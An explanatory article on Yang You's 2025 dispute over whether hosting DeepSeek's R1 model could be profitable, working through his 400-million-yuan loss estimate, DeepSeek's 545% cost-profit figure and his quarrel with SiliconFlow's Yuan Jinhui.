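# Yang You's 2025 dispute over the cost of serving DeepSeek models

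## Luchen, DeepSeek R1 and the service that closed

In February and March 2025, there was a public dispute in China about whether a company could make money by running DeepSeek's R1 language model and charging for its output. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, had released R1 in January for anyone to download. Yang You, a computer scientist and the founder of the AI infrastructure company Luchen, calculated that a company selling R1 at the going price could lose about 400 million yuan (some 55 million US dollars) a month. On 1 March, Luchen announced that it would close its own R1 service. The same day, DeepSeek reported a theoretical profit of 545% of cost. Yang You rejected DeepSeek's figures as a guide for other companies, and he also argued publicly with Yuan Jinhui of the rival provider SiliconFlow.

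### Yang You and his company

Yang You (You Yang with the surname first, as in Chinese) took a master's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. He joined the National University of Singapore (NUS) in August 2020. According to his published CV, he has been a Presidential Young Professor, a tenure-track post for early-career researchers, since January 2021. He still held the post in 2026, according to *NUS Presidential Young Professor Yang You Receives Google Research Award*, an NUS Computing notice about his work on a faster kind of language model.

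Much of his research concerns training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. The National University of Singapore credits his team with speed records for training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in 2017, and for training BERT, an early Google language model, in 2019. Training adjusts the model after each batch of examples. Larger batches let more processors work at the same time but tend to make learning unstable. You's two optimizers (rules for making the adjustments), LARS and LAMB, counter this by scaling the adjustment separately for each layer. With LAMB, he and his co-authors trained BERT in 76 minutes.

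Yang You founded his company in August 2021. It trades as HPC-AI Tech abroad and as Luchen in China, and he says it has raised 70 million dollars. Its best-known product is Colossal-AI, free software for training models too large for the memory of a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computation. *Colossal-AI* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers can use the software to put copies of a model on different GPUs and feed each copy different data, place successive layers on different GPUs, or split the arithmetic inside one layer. The paper reports training up to 2.76 times as fast as on a baseline system. That result applies to training, whereas the 2025 dispute was about inference, which is running a finished model to answer users.

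Luchen also rents out computing power through its Luchen Cloud platform. You has compared the platform to the ride-hailing company Didi, the Taiwanese financial site cnyes reported in a profile of the firm, and he wanted it to let customers train or deploy models two to five times as fast for the same money. By then Luchen had 2,476 paying customers across the cloud platform and a second product, Video Ocean. Funds backed by the Beijing authorities had joined its two latest investment rounds. Its 2024 revenue was 77 million yuan, less than a fifth of what You thought a large R1 provider could lose in a single month.

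### Selling a model by the token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Providers usually quote a price per million tokens, with a higher rate for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text it reads). Most business customers use an application programming interface (API) rather than a chat window. Their own software sends requests to the model through the API, and the provider deducts the charge from an account.

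Model-as-a-service (MaaS) companies host models and sell access to them. Some develop no models of their own. According to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's report on the Luchen affair, these companies take existing models and earn money from API access, private installations, custom development, subscriptions or renting out computing power.

A provider of this sort pays mainly for machines. A machine, or node, is one server with eight GPUs, and it costs about the same per hour whether it is busy or idle. The income from it depends on its throughput, the number of tokens it processes per second for all users combined. A machine that generated 1,000 output tokens a second around the clock would produce 86.4 million tokens a day. At 16 yuan per million, DeepSeek's price for R1's output, those tokens would bring in about 1,380 yuan. If the machine costs more than that a day to run, the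 provider needs higher throughput, a higher price or another source of income, such as the charge for input tokens.

DeepSeek opened this business to other companies on 20 January 2025, when it published the weights of R1 under the MIT License. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up a model. The license allows almost any use, including commercial use, without a fee, and DeepSeek (2025) urged users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" A company with enough GPUs could therefore download R1, run it and sell access to it without paying DeepSeek or having training costs of its own to recover. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, an outside company has to buy access from the developer or one of its partners.

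Free weights also meant that companies hosting the full R1 sold essentially the same text, so customers chose between them on price, speed and reliability. DeepSeek itself was a competitor, and its prices were public. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, a translation of the Chinese announcement, lists 16 yuan per million output tokens and 4 yuan per million input tokens, or 1 yuan for input that the servers have already processed and stored (a cache hit). DeepSeek's English page listed $2.19, $0.55 and $0.14 respectively. The output price matters most for a model like R1 because customers also pay for the long chain of reasoning it writes before it answers.

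These prices were for the full model, which has 671 billion parameters, or weights. Chinese companies advertised it as the "full-blooded" version to distinguish it from six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output and released at the same time. The smaller models need far less hardware, and You's calculation doesn't cover them.

### The rush to host R1

DeepSeek could not keep up with demand. Its user numbers passed 100 million within seven days of the release, according to *DeepSeek R1 来了，点亮数据中心行业新机遇* (2025), a commentary by the credit-rating agency S&P Global China Ratings. From the Lunar New Year at the end of January, users of its app kept getting "server busy" messages, according to *Who Can Harness DeepSeek's Massive Traffic?* by Liu, Qu and Guan (2025) in the magazine Caixin Weekly. By 7 February, DeepSeek had also stopped accepting new payments for its API because it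 was short of server capacity, according to Ning's *DeepSeek Halts API Service* (2025). These problems gave developers who wanted R1 good reason to look for another host.

They soon had many providers to choose from. Huawei's cloud division and SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up, worked through the holiday to get the model online, according to Jiang's *Huawei cloud unit powers DeepSeek models in China’s bid for AI autonomy*. Their service, which Liu and colleagues date to 1 February, ran on Ascend AI chips, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. Gitee AI, a Shenzhen website for developers, offered four R1-based models on processors from the Shanghai chip designer MetaX, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2025). By 17 February, the companies that had deployed R1 included Huawei, Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and China's three big telecom operators, according to S&P Global China Ratings.

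More than 110 companies had "integrated or adapted to" DeepSeek's models by that date, according to *Tech Giants Incur Hefty Loss by Integrating DeepSeek*, an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost. Not all of them were selling tokens. The count includes Moore Threads, which designs chips. For a chip designer, adapting means getting the model to run on its hardware. Even so, a small host entering the market in February faced most of the large Chinese cloud companies at once.

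Some of the large companies were charging nothing. Tencent added R1 to its assistant Yuanbao on 13 February and within days was testing a search function in WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, that gave selected users the full model for free. So many people used it that Tencent began sending WeChat queries on to Yuanbao, according to Liu and colleagues. An industry expert who spoke to TMTPost under a pseudonym saw a business reason for such offers. He said most MaaS revenue comes from projects for business customers, who pay for finished products built on the model, and little comes from API calls alone. A company with a large cloud business can afford to treat cheap tokens as advertising for its other products. Luchen also had a cloud platform to promote, but with revenue of 77 million yuan it had a much smaller budget for doing so.

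### Luchen's service, from launch to closure

Luchen joined the rush in early February, partnering with Huawei to offer an R1 API, a cloud image (a ready-made installation that customers could start on rented machines) and an all-in-one server for customers to run the model on their own premises. All three ran on Huawei's Ascend 910B chip. According to a later unwire.hk article, Luchen gave free trials and advertised performance equal to that of high-end GPUs at lower cost to businesses.

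Yang You argued for the service himself. He said DeepSeek's success had overturned the belief that GPUs far outclassed Chinese chips in performance, value for money and utilisation (the share of paid-for computing capacity that does useful work). He presented the partnership with Ascend as a demonstration of what good software could get out of Chinese hardware. In the cnyes profile, he gave the example of a cluster of Huawei 800I A2 servers that could run the full R1 for nearly 200 users at the same time, which he said would greatly reduce what businesses spent on computing. That saving is hard to check, because calculating a cost per token would also require the number of servers in the cluster and the speed at which each user received text.

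By the middle of the month he sounded much gloomier. He wrote on social media that MaaS might be the least profitable business model in China in the short term. TMTPost quoted the post together with his estimate of the losses. The two positions are in tension but do not quite contradict each other. A business that runs R1 for its own staff gains from any saving on hardware and has no market price to match. But a company selling R1 by the token has to cover the cost of its machines out of 16 yuan per million tokens, and it may fail to do so even on hardware that is cheap for the industry.

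On 1 March, less than a month after the launch, Luchen announced in a short notice on its website that its DeepSeek API would stop in a week, but gave no reason. It asked customers to use up their balances before then or take a full refund.

The usual explanation, that the service cost too much to run, comes from unnamed people close to the company who spoke to the Chinese outlet Sina Tech, and was relayed by TechNode and unwire.hk. Sina's report added that outside hosts struggled to match DeepSeek's costs even though DeepSeek had published parts of its inference software. Unwire.hk attributes the explanation to You in its opening paragraph, but the remarks it quotes from him are about DeepSeek's arithmetic and the MaaS business in general, and include nothing from Luchen's accounts. The explanation is plausible and fits what You had been saying for two weeks, but it came without figures.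 A service can cost too much because its machines are slow, because they sit idle for lack of customers, or because rivals have pushed the price down, and each cause would have different implications for whether R1 could be sold at a profit.

Luchen ran its own copy of R1 and sold access to it through an API, which it then shut down. Some English-language coverage misreported this. TechNode called Luchen the first firm "to officially discontinue use of DeepSeek's API", as though it were a DeepSeek customer that had found the bill too high. *DeepSeek再爆猛料!推理系统成本利润率惊人,影响多大?* (Chen, 2025), a Chinese report on the news site Huanqiu, correctly says that Luchen would stop *providing* a DeepSeek API service. The refunds also suggest that Luchen was the seller, since only a seller holds customers' balances. The mistake matters because a company that buys tokens from DeepSeek pays the list price, whatever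 they cost to produce, whereas Luchen had to cover the costs of its own machines and software.

TechNode also placed the notice "just days after" DeepSeek's profit figures, but both appeared on 1 March. Chen places Luchen's announcement after DeepSeek's, while unwire.hk describes the two as almost simultaneous. DeepSeek reported a 545% return on the same model that Luchen was giving up, but no press account contains evidence that either announcement caused the other. DeepSeek released its figures as an extra at the end of a week of software releases, and You had been saying since mid-February that hosting R1 lost money.

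## You's calculation of a 400-million-yuan monthly loss

Yang You posted his estimate on social media. According to unwire.hk, he later deleted posts and apologised when DeepSeek's supporters attacked him online, so the wording of the estimate comes from press reports. In those reports, he estimates a loss of 400 million yuan a month and claims that more users would mean higher costs and larger losses. The two claims need separate tests, because a host could be losing money in February 2025 and still expect extra customers to reduce the loss.

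### The sum

Yang You started with a provider that generates 100 billion output tokens a day. At 16 yuan per million tokens, that brings in 1.6 million yuan a day, or 48 million in a 30-day month. He thought this would take about 4,000 machines with H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made to comply with US export rules. He put the cost of the machines at 450 million yuan a month, based on the H800's market price or its depreciation. That leaves a monthly loss of 402 million yuan, which he rounded to 400 million.

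TMTPost's English report of the same calculation gives a cost of 4.5 billion yuan and a loss of 4 billion, both ten times too large. Those amounts imply monthly revenue of about 500 million yuan, but the price and daily volume in the article give 48 million, which is consistent with a cost of 450 million and a loss of 400 million. The error probably arose in translation. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million (*yi*), so 4.5 *yi* is 450 million.

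TMTPost also reported a version of the calculation for chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs. With the same correction, monthly revenue is 45 million yuan, cost is 270 million and the loss is 225 million. Revenue may be lower than in the Nvidia version because You counted 28 days for February. The AMD machines would cost much less than the Nvidia ones, but still six times the revenue. TMTPost doesn't name the chip or give the number of machines, so the saving could come from cheaper hardware or faster output.

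### What the sum assumes

At 100 billion tokens a day across 4,000 machines, each machine generates 25 million tokens a day, or about 289 a second. Each costs 3,750 yuan a day, or about 19.5 yuan (2.7 dollars) per GPU per hour. The provider therefore spends 150 yuan on every million tokens and sells them for 16. To cover its daily cost at that price, a machine would have to generate 234 million tokens a day, or about 2,700 a second, which is more than nine times the output You assumed.

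The daily volume of 100 billion tokens affects the size of the loss but not whether there is one. On the same assumptions, a provider with a hundredth of the volume would lose 4 million yuan a month. You was describing a very large business, with monthly revenue of 48 million yuan, more than seven times Luchen's monthly average in 2024.

His calculation leaves out what customers pay for input tokens. If customers sent four input tokens for every output token, all at DeepSeek's full price of 4 yuan per million, revenue would double to 96 million yuan, and the provider would still lose 354 million. Breaking even would take more than 33 input tokens for every output token, even if the machines could read them at no extra cost. Summarising long documents might reach such a ratio, but R1's long chains of reasoning lower it by adding output tokens.

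The rent is ordinary for the time. DeepSeek assumed 2 dollars per GPU-hour for its own H800s, according to the technology site The Decoder. Phala's *The Open-Source AI Paradox* (2025), an analysis by a cloud-computing company, uses 1.90 to 2.50 dollars for the H200, a later Nvidia chip with more memory. At 2 dollars, You's 4,000 machines would cost about 334 million yuan a month, and the loss would be 286 million. If each machine generated only 289 tokens a second, the provider would break even only if it rented each GPU for about 2 yuan (less than 30 US cents) an hour.

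Few Chinese hosts could have built this service. The H20, a version with less computing power, was the only chip in Nvidia's H100 family still available to Chinese providers at the start of 2025, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Luchen ran R1 on Huawei chips, so the calculation does not reflect its own costs either.

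### Why a machine might write only 289 tokens a second

The loss therefore depends mainly on throughput. Press accounts give the figure of 4,000 machines without explaining how You reached it, but a host's throughput could be that low for several reasons.

Inference begins with prefill, which processes the whole input at once. Decoding then generates the answer one token at a time, and the GPUs have to fetch weights from memory for each token. With few users, the GPUs spend most of their time fetching weights rather than calculating. Hosts therefore group requests into a batch, so that a single pass through the weights produces a token for every request in it. Throughput is then roughly the number of requests multiplied by the speed at which each user receives text. At 20 tokens a second per user, You's throughput figure corresponds to about 14 simultaneous requests per machine, and breaking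 even would take about 136.

Small batches are especially wasteful with R1. Most of its 671 billion parameters sit in specialised blocks called experts, and the model uses only about 37 billion parameters for any one token. Because different requests use different experts, a moderately sized batch can force the GPUs to fetch most of the model while giving each expert only a few tokens to process. The cost per token falls substantially only when the batch is large enough to give each expert many tokens.

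The model's size is another problem, because R1's weights take up about 671 gigabytes and eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each hold only 640. A host using H800s therefore has to split the full model between two machines, and the connection between them can become the bottleneck, as the Chinese blog post *如果搞了几台服务器,本地模型也“飞”不起来怎么办?* (2025) explained on 17 February. Its author was as pessimistic as You, and concluded that a host without a huge cluster would lose more with every customer it gained. The H800 is at a disadvantage here because its network bandwidth is lower than the H100's, although its computing power is the same, according to Patel and colleagues.

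Software could also make a large difference. Volcano Engine (Volcengine), the cloud division of TikTok's owner ByteDance, compared its own serving software with SGLang, a free program that many hosts used for R1. Its *veMLP xLLM 推理引擎PD分离部署DeepSeek R1,最高吞吐提升5倍* (2025) reports up to five times the throughput on at least two servers with H100-generation GPUs. Volcano Engine ran prefill and decoding on separate machines, which keeps a long input from delaying other users' answers. Even a fivefold gain, which is a vendor's best case, would raise 289 tokens a second to only about 1,450, a little over half of what a machine needs to break even.

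A host may also accept low throughput to give customers faster text. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) explains that larger batches cut the cost per token but make each user wait longer. This trade-off was still steep in runs from February 2026, for which SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74.2 tokens a second per GPU, or about 590 per machine, when each user receives 50 tokens a second.

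The figure of 289 tokens a second is an average over the whole day. A machine that generated 870 tokens a second for eight hours and was idle for the other 16 would have about the same average.

### What ordinary machines achieved

One test from the spring of 2025 came very close to You's figure. In *8卡H20运行DeepSeek-V3-0324性能和推理实测*, the blogger 特沃兹道 (2025) loaded DeepSeek's V3-0324 onto a single machine with eight H20s, which have enough memory to hold it. V3-0324 is an update of V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, and is about the same size. The blogger used vLLM, another free serving program, and sent up to 50 requests at once, each asking for an introduction to the history of China. With 50 requests, the machine generated 288 to 348 tokens a second, depending on the maximum answer length. A compressed version of R1, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory, generated roughly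 400 to 546.

The machine had not reached its limit, however. In the runs with short answers, one request produced about 7 tokens a second, ten produced 71 in total and fifty produced 348. Output was still rising almost in proportion to the number of requests when the test stopped, and the memory set aside for ongoing requests was less than 40% full. Given these results, 289 is a believable figure for a lightly loaded machine running standard software. The service could also be very slow, since a 3,000-token answer takes about seven minutes at 7 tokens a second.

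Nvidia had reported a much higher throughput in January, when it launched its own packaged version of R1: up to 3,872 tokens a second on one machine with eight H200s. At that speed and the rent You assumed, the machine would produce a million tokens for about 11 yuan, well below the price. But it would have to average about 70% of that peak around the clock to break even, and an H200 would normally cost more to rent than an H800. DeepSeek reported far more from its H800s, 14,800 output tokens a second per machine in decoding, using a system of more than 200 machines.

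Throughput was also improving quickly. NVIDIA said at its March 2025 conference that throughput for R1 had increased about 36 times since January. Part of that increase came from its newest chips, which Chinese hosts could not legally buy, but an estimate from February could still soon be out of date.

You's throughput figure is therefore realistic for a small host with few customers and untuned software, but much less so for the company in his calculation, which sells 100 billion tokens a day. That company would have enough traffic to fill large batches, and its machine bill of 450 million yuan a month would give it every reason to improve its software. Doubling throughput would halve the number of machines it needs and save 225 million yuan a month. The calculation reaches a monthly loss of 400 million yuan by combining a small host's throughput with a large host's volume.

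The more modest claim, that many hosts were losing money on R1 in February 2025, is probably right. A newcomer with 14 requests per machine could not cover its costs at 16 yuan per million tokens, and it was competing with free offers from much larger companies. Patel and colleagues thought even DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain market share, although they wrote a month before DeepSeek published its own figures. The size of the hosts' losses is unknown because their accounts are not available.

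### Whether more users mean larger losses

If every million tokens costs 150 yuan to produce and sells for 16, the host loses 134 yuan per million tokens, and doubling its sales doubles its loss. You's claim about growth follows if the cost per token stays the same as volume rises. That cost usually falls, because a machine's daily cost is fixed and each additional request adds income at very little extra cost until the machine is full.

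The table shows this for one machine at You's cost and DeepSeek's output price, if each user receives 20 tokens a second all day.

| Requests at a time | Output tokens per second | Income per day (yuan) | Cost per million tokens (yuan) | Profit or loss per day (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 280 | 387 | 155 | −3,363 |
| 70 | 1,400 | 1,935 | 31 | −1,815 |
| 140 | 2,800 | 3,871 | 15.5 | +121 |

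In practice, each user receives text more slowly as the batch grows, so the improvement would be less smooth. But the loss still shrinks as use increases, and a host that can fit enough requests onto the machine eventually makes a profit. A larger host also has an advantage with DeepSeek's models because it can spread the experts over more machines. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), a study by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, finds that the throughput of each machine rises as more machines join the system.

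Phala's estimates for hosts of DeepSeek V3 show the same pattern. Using public traffic data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to competing hosts, Phala estimated that only three of 14 providers made money at a rent of 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour. The busiest earned about 1,315 dollars a day after costs, while the one with the least revenue lost about 263 dollars a day. These estimates are weaker evidence than they seem, because Phala gave nearly every provider the same fixed cost, that of six H200s, so those with more revenue necessarily appeared more profitable. Phala also left out customers who came to the providers directly.

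You's claim would still hold under some conditions. If slow connections or poor software limit a machine to a few hundred tokens a second, a host whose machines are full has to rent more to take on new customers, and each new machine also loses money. Promising very fast text can have the same effect, because it keeps batches small. Growth can also increase losses if the host attracts customers by cutting prices, which TMTPost described Chinese providers as doing aggressively.

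SiliconFlow's later results are a reason not to dismiss the claim altogether. Its daily token volume rose 12-fold between December 2024 and April 2026, but its gross margin (revenue minus direct costs, as a share of revenue) was −24% in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Surging users, widening losses, and leased compute*. SiliconFlow therefore spent 1.24 yuan for every yuan of revenue, while the company in You's calculation would have spent more than nine.

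## DeepSeek's 545% figure and You's objection to it

On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek published figures from its own service that showed far higher throughput than You had assumed for the same type of machine. They appeared in DeepSeek's *Day 6*, an overview of the system that runs V3 and R1. The company also posted the overview on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The figures cover all requests to the two models through the app, website and API in the 24 hours to noon on 28 February, Beijing time.

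### How DeepSeek arrived at 545%

In those 24 hours the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. The number of machines in use peaked at 278 and averaged 226.75. Each machine had eight GPUs, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, so the total cost for the day was $87,072.

To estimate income, DeepSeek applied R1's list prices to every token, regardless of which model had processed it or whether anyone had paid. At those prices, the 342 billion input tokens already in the cache would bring in about $48,000 at $0.14 per million, the other 266 billion input tokens about $146,000 at $0.55, and the output tokens about $368,000 at $2.19. The total is within $100 of the $562,027 that DeepSeek reported.

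Subtracting the cost leaves $474,955, or 545% of the cost. The Chinese technology site 智东西 converted the amount to about 3.46 million yuan. TechNode and The Decoder both called the 545% a profit margin, but a margin is a share of revenue and cannot exceed 100%. DeepSeek's gross margin on these figures would be about 85%, which is the number comparable to SiliconFlow's −24%.

You's calculation left out input tokens, which account for about a third of DeepSeek's theoretical income. This omission does not explain the large gap between the two results, because output tokens alone would have brought in 4.2 times the cost of the machines.

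DeepSeek also reported that machines doing prefill processed an average of 73,700 input tokens a second each, while those doing decoding produced an average of 14,800 output tokens a second each. At those speeds, the day's tokens would have occupied about 95 machines for prefill and 131 for decoding, which together match the reported average of about 227. The figures are consistent, although they all come from DeepSeek. Output across the whole fleet averaged about 8,600 tokens a second per machine, which is the fair figure to compare with You's 289.

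### How the system gets its throughput

Most layers of R1 contain 256 experts, and the model uses eight of them for each token, so an expert receives, on average, one token in 32. You's figures imply 14 requests per machine, and at that load few experts have more than one token to process at a given step.

DeepSeek's solution is expert parallelism, which spreads the experts over many machines that work as a single unit. A decoding unit has 18 machines, or 144 GPUs. DeepSeek adds 32 duplicate experts per layer, making 288, so each GPU holds only two of them, plus a shared expert that processes every token. A prefill unit has four machines, and each GPU holds nine experts plus the shared one.

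All the requests in a unit use the same set of experts, which makes very large batches possible. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens a second on average. At that speed, a machine producing 14,800 tokens a second handles about 700 requests at once, and a decoding unit handles more than 12,000. Each expert then processes roughly 400 tokens at each step, so one fetch of its weights serves all of them.

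Expert parallelism also frees memory for requests. While writing an answer, the model keeps intermediate results for all the text so far in a key-value (KV) cache. DeepSeek reported an average length of 4,989 tokens for this cache. *DeepSeek Open Infra*, a set of lecture slides by Srivathsun (2025), gives its size as about 70 kilobytes per token after compression. On those numbers, 700 requests need about 245 gigabytes, which a machine has room for only because it stores a small part of the model.

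The drawback is heavy traffic between machines. In each layer, a GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. Those GPUs process them and return the results, which the first GPU puts back in their original order. On H800s, which have reduced network bandwidth, waiting for this traffic could easily cancel out the gain from larger batches.

DeepSeek avoids most of the waiting by dividing each batch into two smaller ones. While data for one half is travelling, the GPUs process the other half. During prefill, the two halves take turns. Decoding steps take different amounts of time, so DeepSeek splits attention (the part of a layer that relates each token to the text before it) into two steps and arranges the work as a five-stage pipeline.

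A unit can go no faster than its busiest GPU, because the others have to wait for its results. DeepSeek therefore gives each GPU a similar number of input tokens during prefill, and a similar number of requests and a similar amount of cached text during decoding. Some experts are also used more than others, and a separate balancer distributes their work so that no GPU receives far more tokens than the rest.

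Chat software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message, so much of the input is text the system has already processed. DeepSeek stores the earlier results in a separate cache on disk and loads them when the same text returns, as happened with 56.3% of the input tokens in the sample. Its prefill speed of 73,700 tokens a second includes these cache hits, and the machines processed only about 32,000 new tokens a second. A host whose customers sent a different document each time would need more machines to process the same amount of text, although it could charge the higher price for uncached input.

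The final saving comes from scheduling. DeepSeek uses all the available machines for inference during the day, then transfers some of them to research and training at night, when fewer people use the service. The 87,072-dollar cost covers only the hours machines spent on inference. If DeepSeek had paid for 278 machines 24 hours a day, the cost would have been 106,752 dollars and the cost-profit ratio 426%. A host with no research of its own would be in roughly that position unless it could rent machines by the hour.

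DeepSeek ran the models at the same numerical precision as in training, so this throughput did not come from compressing them further. It did accept fairly slow text generation, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a deliberate choice by a company more interested in research than in its users' experience.

### Theoretical and actual income

DeepSeek acknowledged that its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical figure because it charged less for V3 than for R1, offered its app and website for free, and gave API customers a discount at night.

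DeepSeek's published machine cost is 15.5% of its theoretical income, so the service would break even if DeepSeek collected about that share. V3's standard prices were 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens, half of R1's, according to 格隆匯's *算力吃緊!DeepSeek已暫停API服務充值* (2025). If every token had sold at V3's prices, income would still have been more than three times the cost. The night discount was as much as 75%, according to Pandaily. Even with 75% off R1's prices all day, income would have been about 140,000 dollars, or 1.6 times the cost.

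Free use could make a much larger difference. DeepSeek did not publish the API's share of the traffic, so outsiders cannot tell whether the service made money that day. If paying customers had the same mix of input and output as everyone else, they would have needed to account for 15.5% of the tokens at R1's full prices, or about 31% at V3's, for the service to break even. It is quite possible that the API's share was below that, given how popular DeepSeek's free app had become.

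Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* adds that users would not have made many of these requests if DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for all of them. Chinese users had free alternatives, and Baidu had just announced that its Ernie chatbot would become free. This is a good reason not to treat the $562,027 as revenue that DeepSeek chose to forgo. It matters less for the 545% figure, because DeepSeek could run fewer machines if it had fewer users. At the average speed in the sample, one 18-machine decoding unit generates about 23 billion tokens a day, or 14% of the day's output, so DeepSeek could have lost most of its traffic and still had enough to fill a unit.

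According to the same article, the calculation seems to leave out research and training costs. Those costs affect whether DeepSeek as a whole was profitable, but they matter much less to the dispute with You because other hosts of R1 did not have to pay them.

### You's objection

Yang You replied on social media that the calculation was of no use as a reference, unwire.hk reported. He argued that DeepSeek's figures described machines running at full capacity on traffic from its app and website, whereas an API service does not normally run at full capacity. He said a model-as-a-service (MaaS) provider needs an extra five times the computing power to be stable.

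Business customers expect their software to get an answer even at the busiest moment, so a host that serves them needs spare machines for sudden increases in demand. DeepSeek, by contrast, could let users of its free app wait or turn them away. Ning reported that DeepSeek had even stopped taking new API payments three weeks before the sample. A service with more demand than it can handle will have very few idle machines.

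You's "extra five times" could mean five times DeepSeek's capacity in total, or six times if the reserve is added to the original machines. The table applies both readings to DeepSeek's figures, then combines the five-times reading with a higher rent or a lower price. The last row assumes that V3's price for cached input was also half of R1's.

| Capacity, rent and price | Cost per day (dollars) | Income per day (dollars) | Profit or loss per day (dollars) |
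|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own figures | 87,072 | 562,027 | +474,955 |
| Five times the capacity | 435,360 | 562,027 | +126,667 |
| Six times the capacity | 522,432 | 562,027 | +39,595 |
| Five times the capacity, You's rent | about 586,000 | 562,027 | about −24,000 |
| Five times the capacity, V3's prices | 435,360 | about 281,000 | about −154,000 |

At DeepSeek's rent and R1's full prices, then, the reserve eliminates most of the profit but does not cause a loss. A host with five times the capacity has to collect 77% of the theoretical income to break even, compared with 15.5% for DeepSeek. Discounts, free trials or a price war could easily take away the other 23%.

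It is unclear whether a host needs that much reserve. Unwire.hk reports the factor of five without explaining how it was derived, and DeepSeek's busiest period required only 23% more machines than its average. That peak may understate demand, because DeepSeek could not use more machines than it had. Demand also probably varies more at a small host, where one large customer can change the total. Still, a fivefold reserve means about 80% of the capacity is idle on average, and such a host would have good reason to sell cheap tokens at quiet times, as DeepSeek did at night.

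A stronger argument for You's position is that even one decoding unit of the kind DeepSeek used would have been hard for a company of Luchen's size to fill. The unit's 23 billion tokens a day would sell for about 11 million yuan a month at R1's output price, while Luchen's average monthly revenue in 2024, from all its products, was about 6.4 million. To fill the unit, such a company would first have had to become mainly a seller of R1 tokens and succeed at it. It could have built a smaller unit, but each GPU would then have held more experts and had less memory left for requests.

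### Where the two calculations differ

| | You | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per day | 100 billion | 168 billion |
| Machines | 4,000 | 226.75 on average |
| Output tokens per second per machine | 289 | about 8,600 |
| Rent per GPU-hour | about 2.70 dollars | 2 dollars |
| Income from input tokens | none | about 194,000 dollars a day |
| Machine cost per million output tokens | 150 yuan | about 3.8 yuan |

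You's cost per output token is about 40 times DeepSeek's. You's rent is about a third higher, and the rest of the gap comes from DeepSeek's throughput, which is about 30 times You's.

Exchanging the assumptions one at a time shows that throughput matters more than rent. You's company loses money at either rent, and with You's rent DeepSeek's cost-profit ratio falls only from 545% to about 380%. But with DeepSeek's throughput, You's company would need only about 135 machines, which would cost about 15 million yuan a month, while output tokens would bring in 48 million. DeepSeek would have needed about 6,700 machines at You's throughput and would have lost about 2 million dollars in a day, even at R1's full prices.

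You's point about idle machines explains only part of the difference in throughput. A fivefold reserve would reduce DeepSeek's average from 8,600 tokens a second per machine to about 1,700, which is still six times what he assumed. The rest of the gap must come from how well the machines perform when they are working, which depends on software, network connections and batch size.

Other hosts had little time to close that gap before Luchen gave up. During its week of software releases, DeepSeek published its library for sending tokens between experts on 25 February and its expert load balancer on 27 February. You had published his estimate before either was available. Luchen could not simply have installed all of the released software anyway, because DeepSeek had written important parts of it for Nvidia's chips and Luchen's service ran on Huawei's. By May, hosts with Nvidia hardware could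 use a free system, described in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), that nearly matched DeepSeek's reported throughput.

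## The quarrel with SiliconFlow and the later evidence

Yuan Jinhui, You's opponent in early March 2025, ran SiliconFlow, a company much like Luchen. It also offered R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it stayed in the business that Luchen was leaving. Yuan had also started out in training software. He founded OneFlow in 2017 to make training large neural networks more efficient, and turned to inference only with SiliconFlow, according to Hu in *SiliconFlow does AI integration*.

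### The exchange of March 2025

The two founders argued in public, and some of it was personal. Yang You deleted posts, so the order and exact wording of the replies cannot be reconstructed. Their disagreement about the business is clearer. Yang You thought selling tokens might be the least profitable business model in China in the short term. Yuan said in a 2025 interview that a host's profit depends on its engineering skill, citing his own company as an example. In April 2025 SiliconFlow adopted large-scale expert parallelism, as DeepSeek had done. Yuan said this increased output per unit of computing power dozens of times over.

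Yang You had also questioned the 5.58 million dollars that DeepSeek was said to have spent on training, a figure that doesn't affect what a host pays to serve the model. According to unwire.hk, he argued that this was the cost of a single experiment, and that developing a large model might take dozens. He was right that the figure leaves a lot out. It comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which multiplies about 2.79 million H800 GPU-hours by a rental price of 2 dollars each, and it doesn't cover R1. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek, computing, and a victory for open-source over closed-source* quotes the same report's caveat that the sum covers only the "formal training" of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. "Dozens" is You's own estimate, and even if it is correct, the total need not be dozens of times higher, because many experiments are much smaller than the final run.

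Yang You apologized when DeepSeek's supporters attacked him, but it is unclear which remarks prompted the apology. The opening paragraph of Unwire.hk's article connects it with his remarks about the cost of serving R1, while the end of the article mentions it right after his doubts about the training figure. Neither passage mentions a correction to the 400-million-yuan estimate.

On 5 March, about three days before its R1 service ended, Luchen announced that it was on friendly terms with the other party and would focus on other products.

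Yang You's company, Luchen, was still one of SiliconFlow's direct competitors in 2026, according to Hu. At a Beijing conference that June, Yang You named communication and memory as the two bottlenecks in AI computing, according to 新浪财经's *潞晨科技尤洋：AI算力面临通信与内存两大瓶颈* (2026). Both bottlenecks had held back small hosts of R1 in early 2025.

### What other hosts achieved

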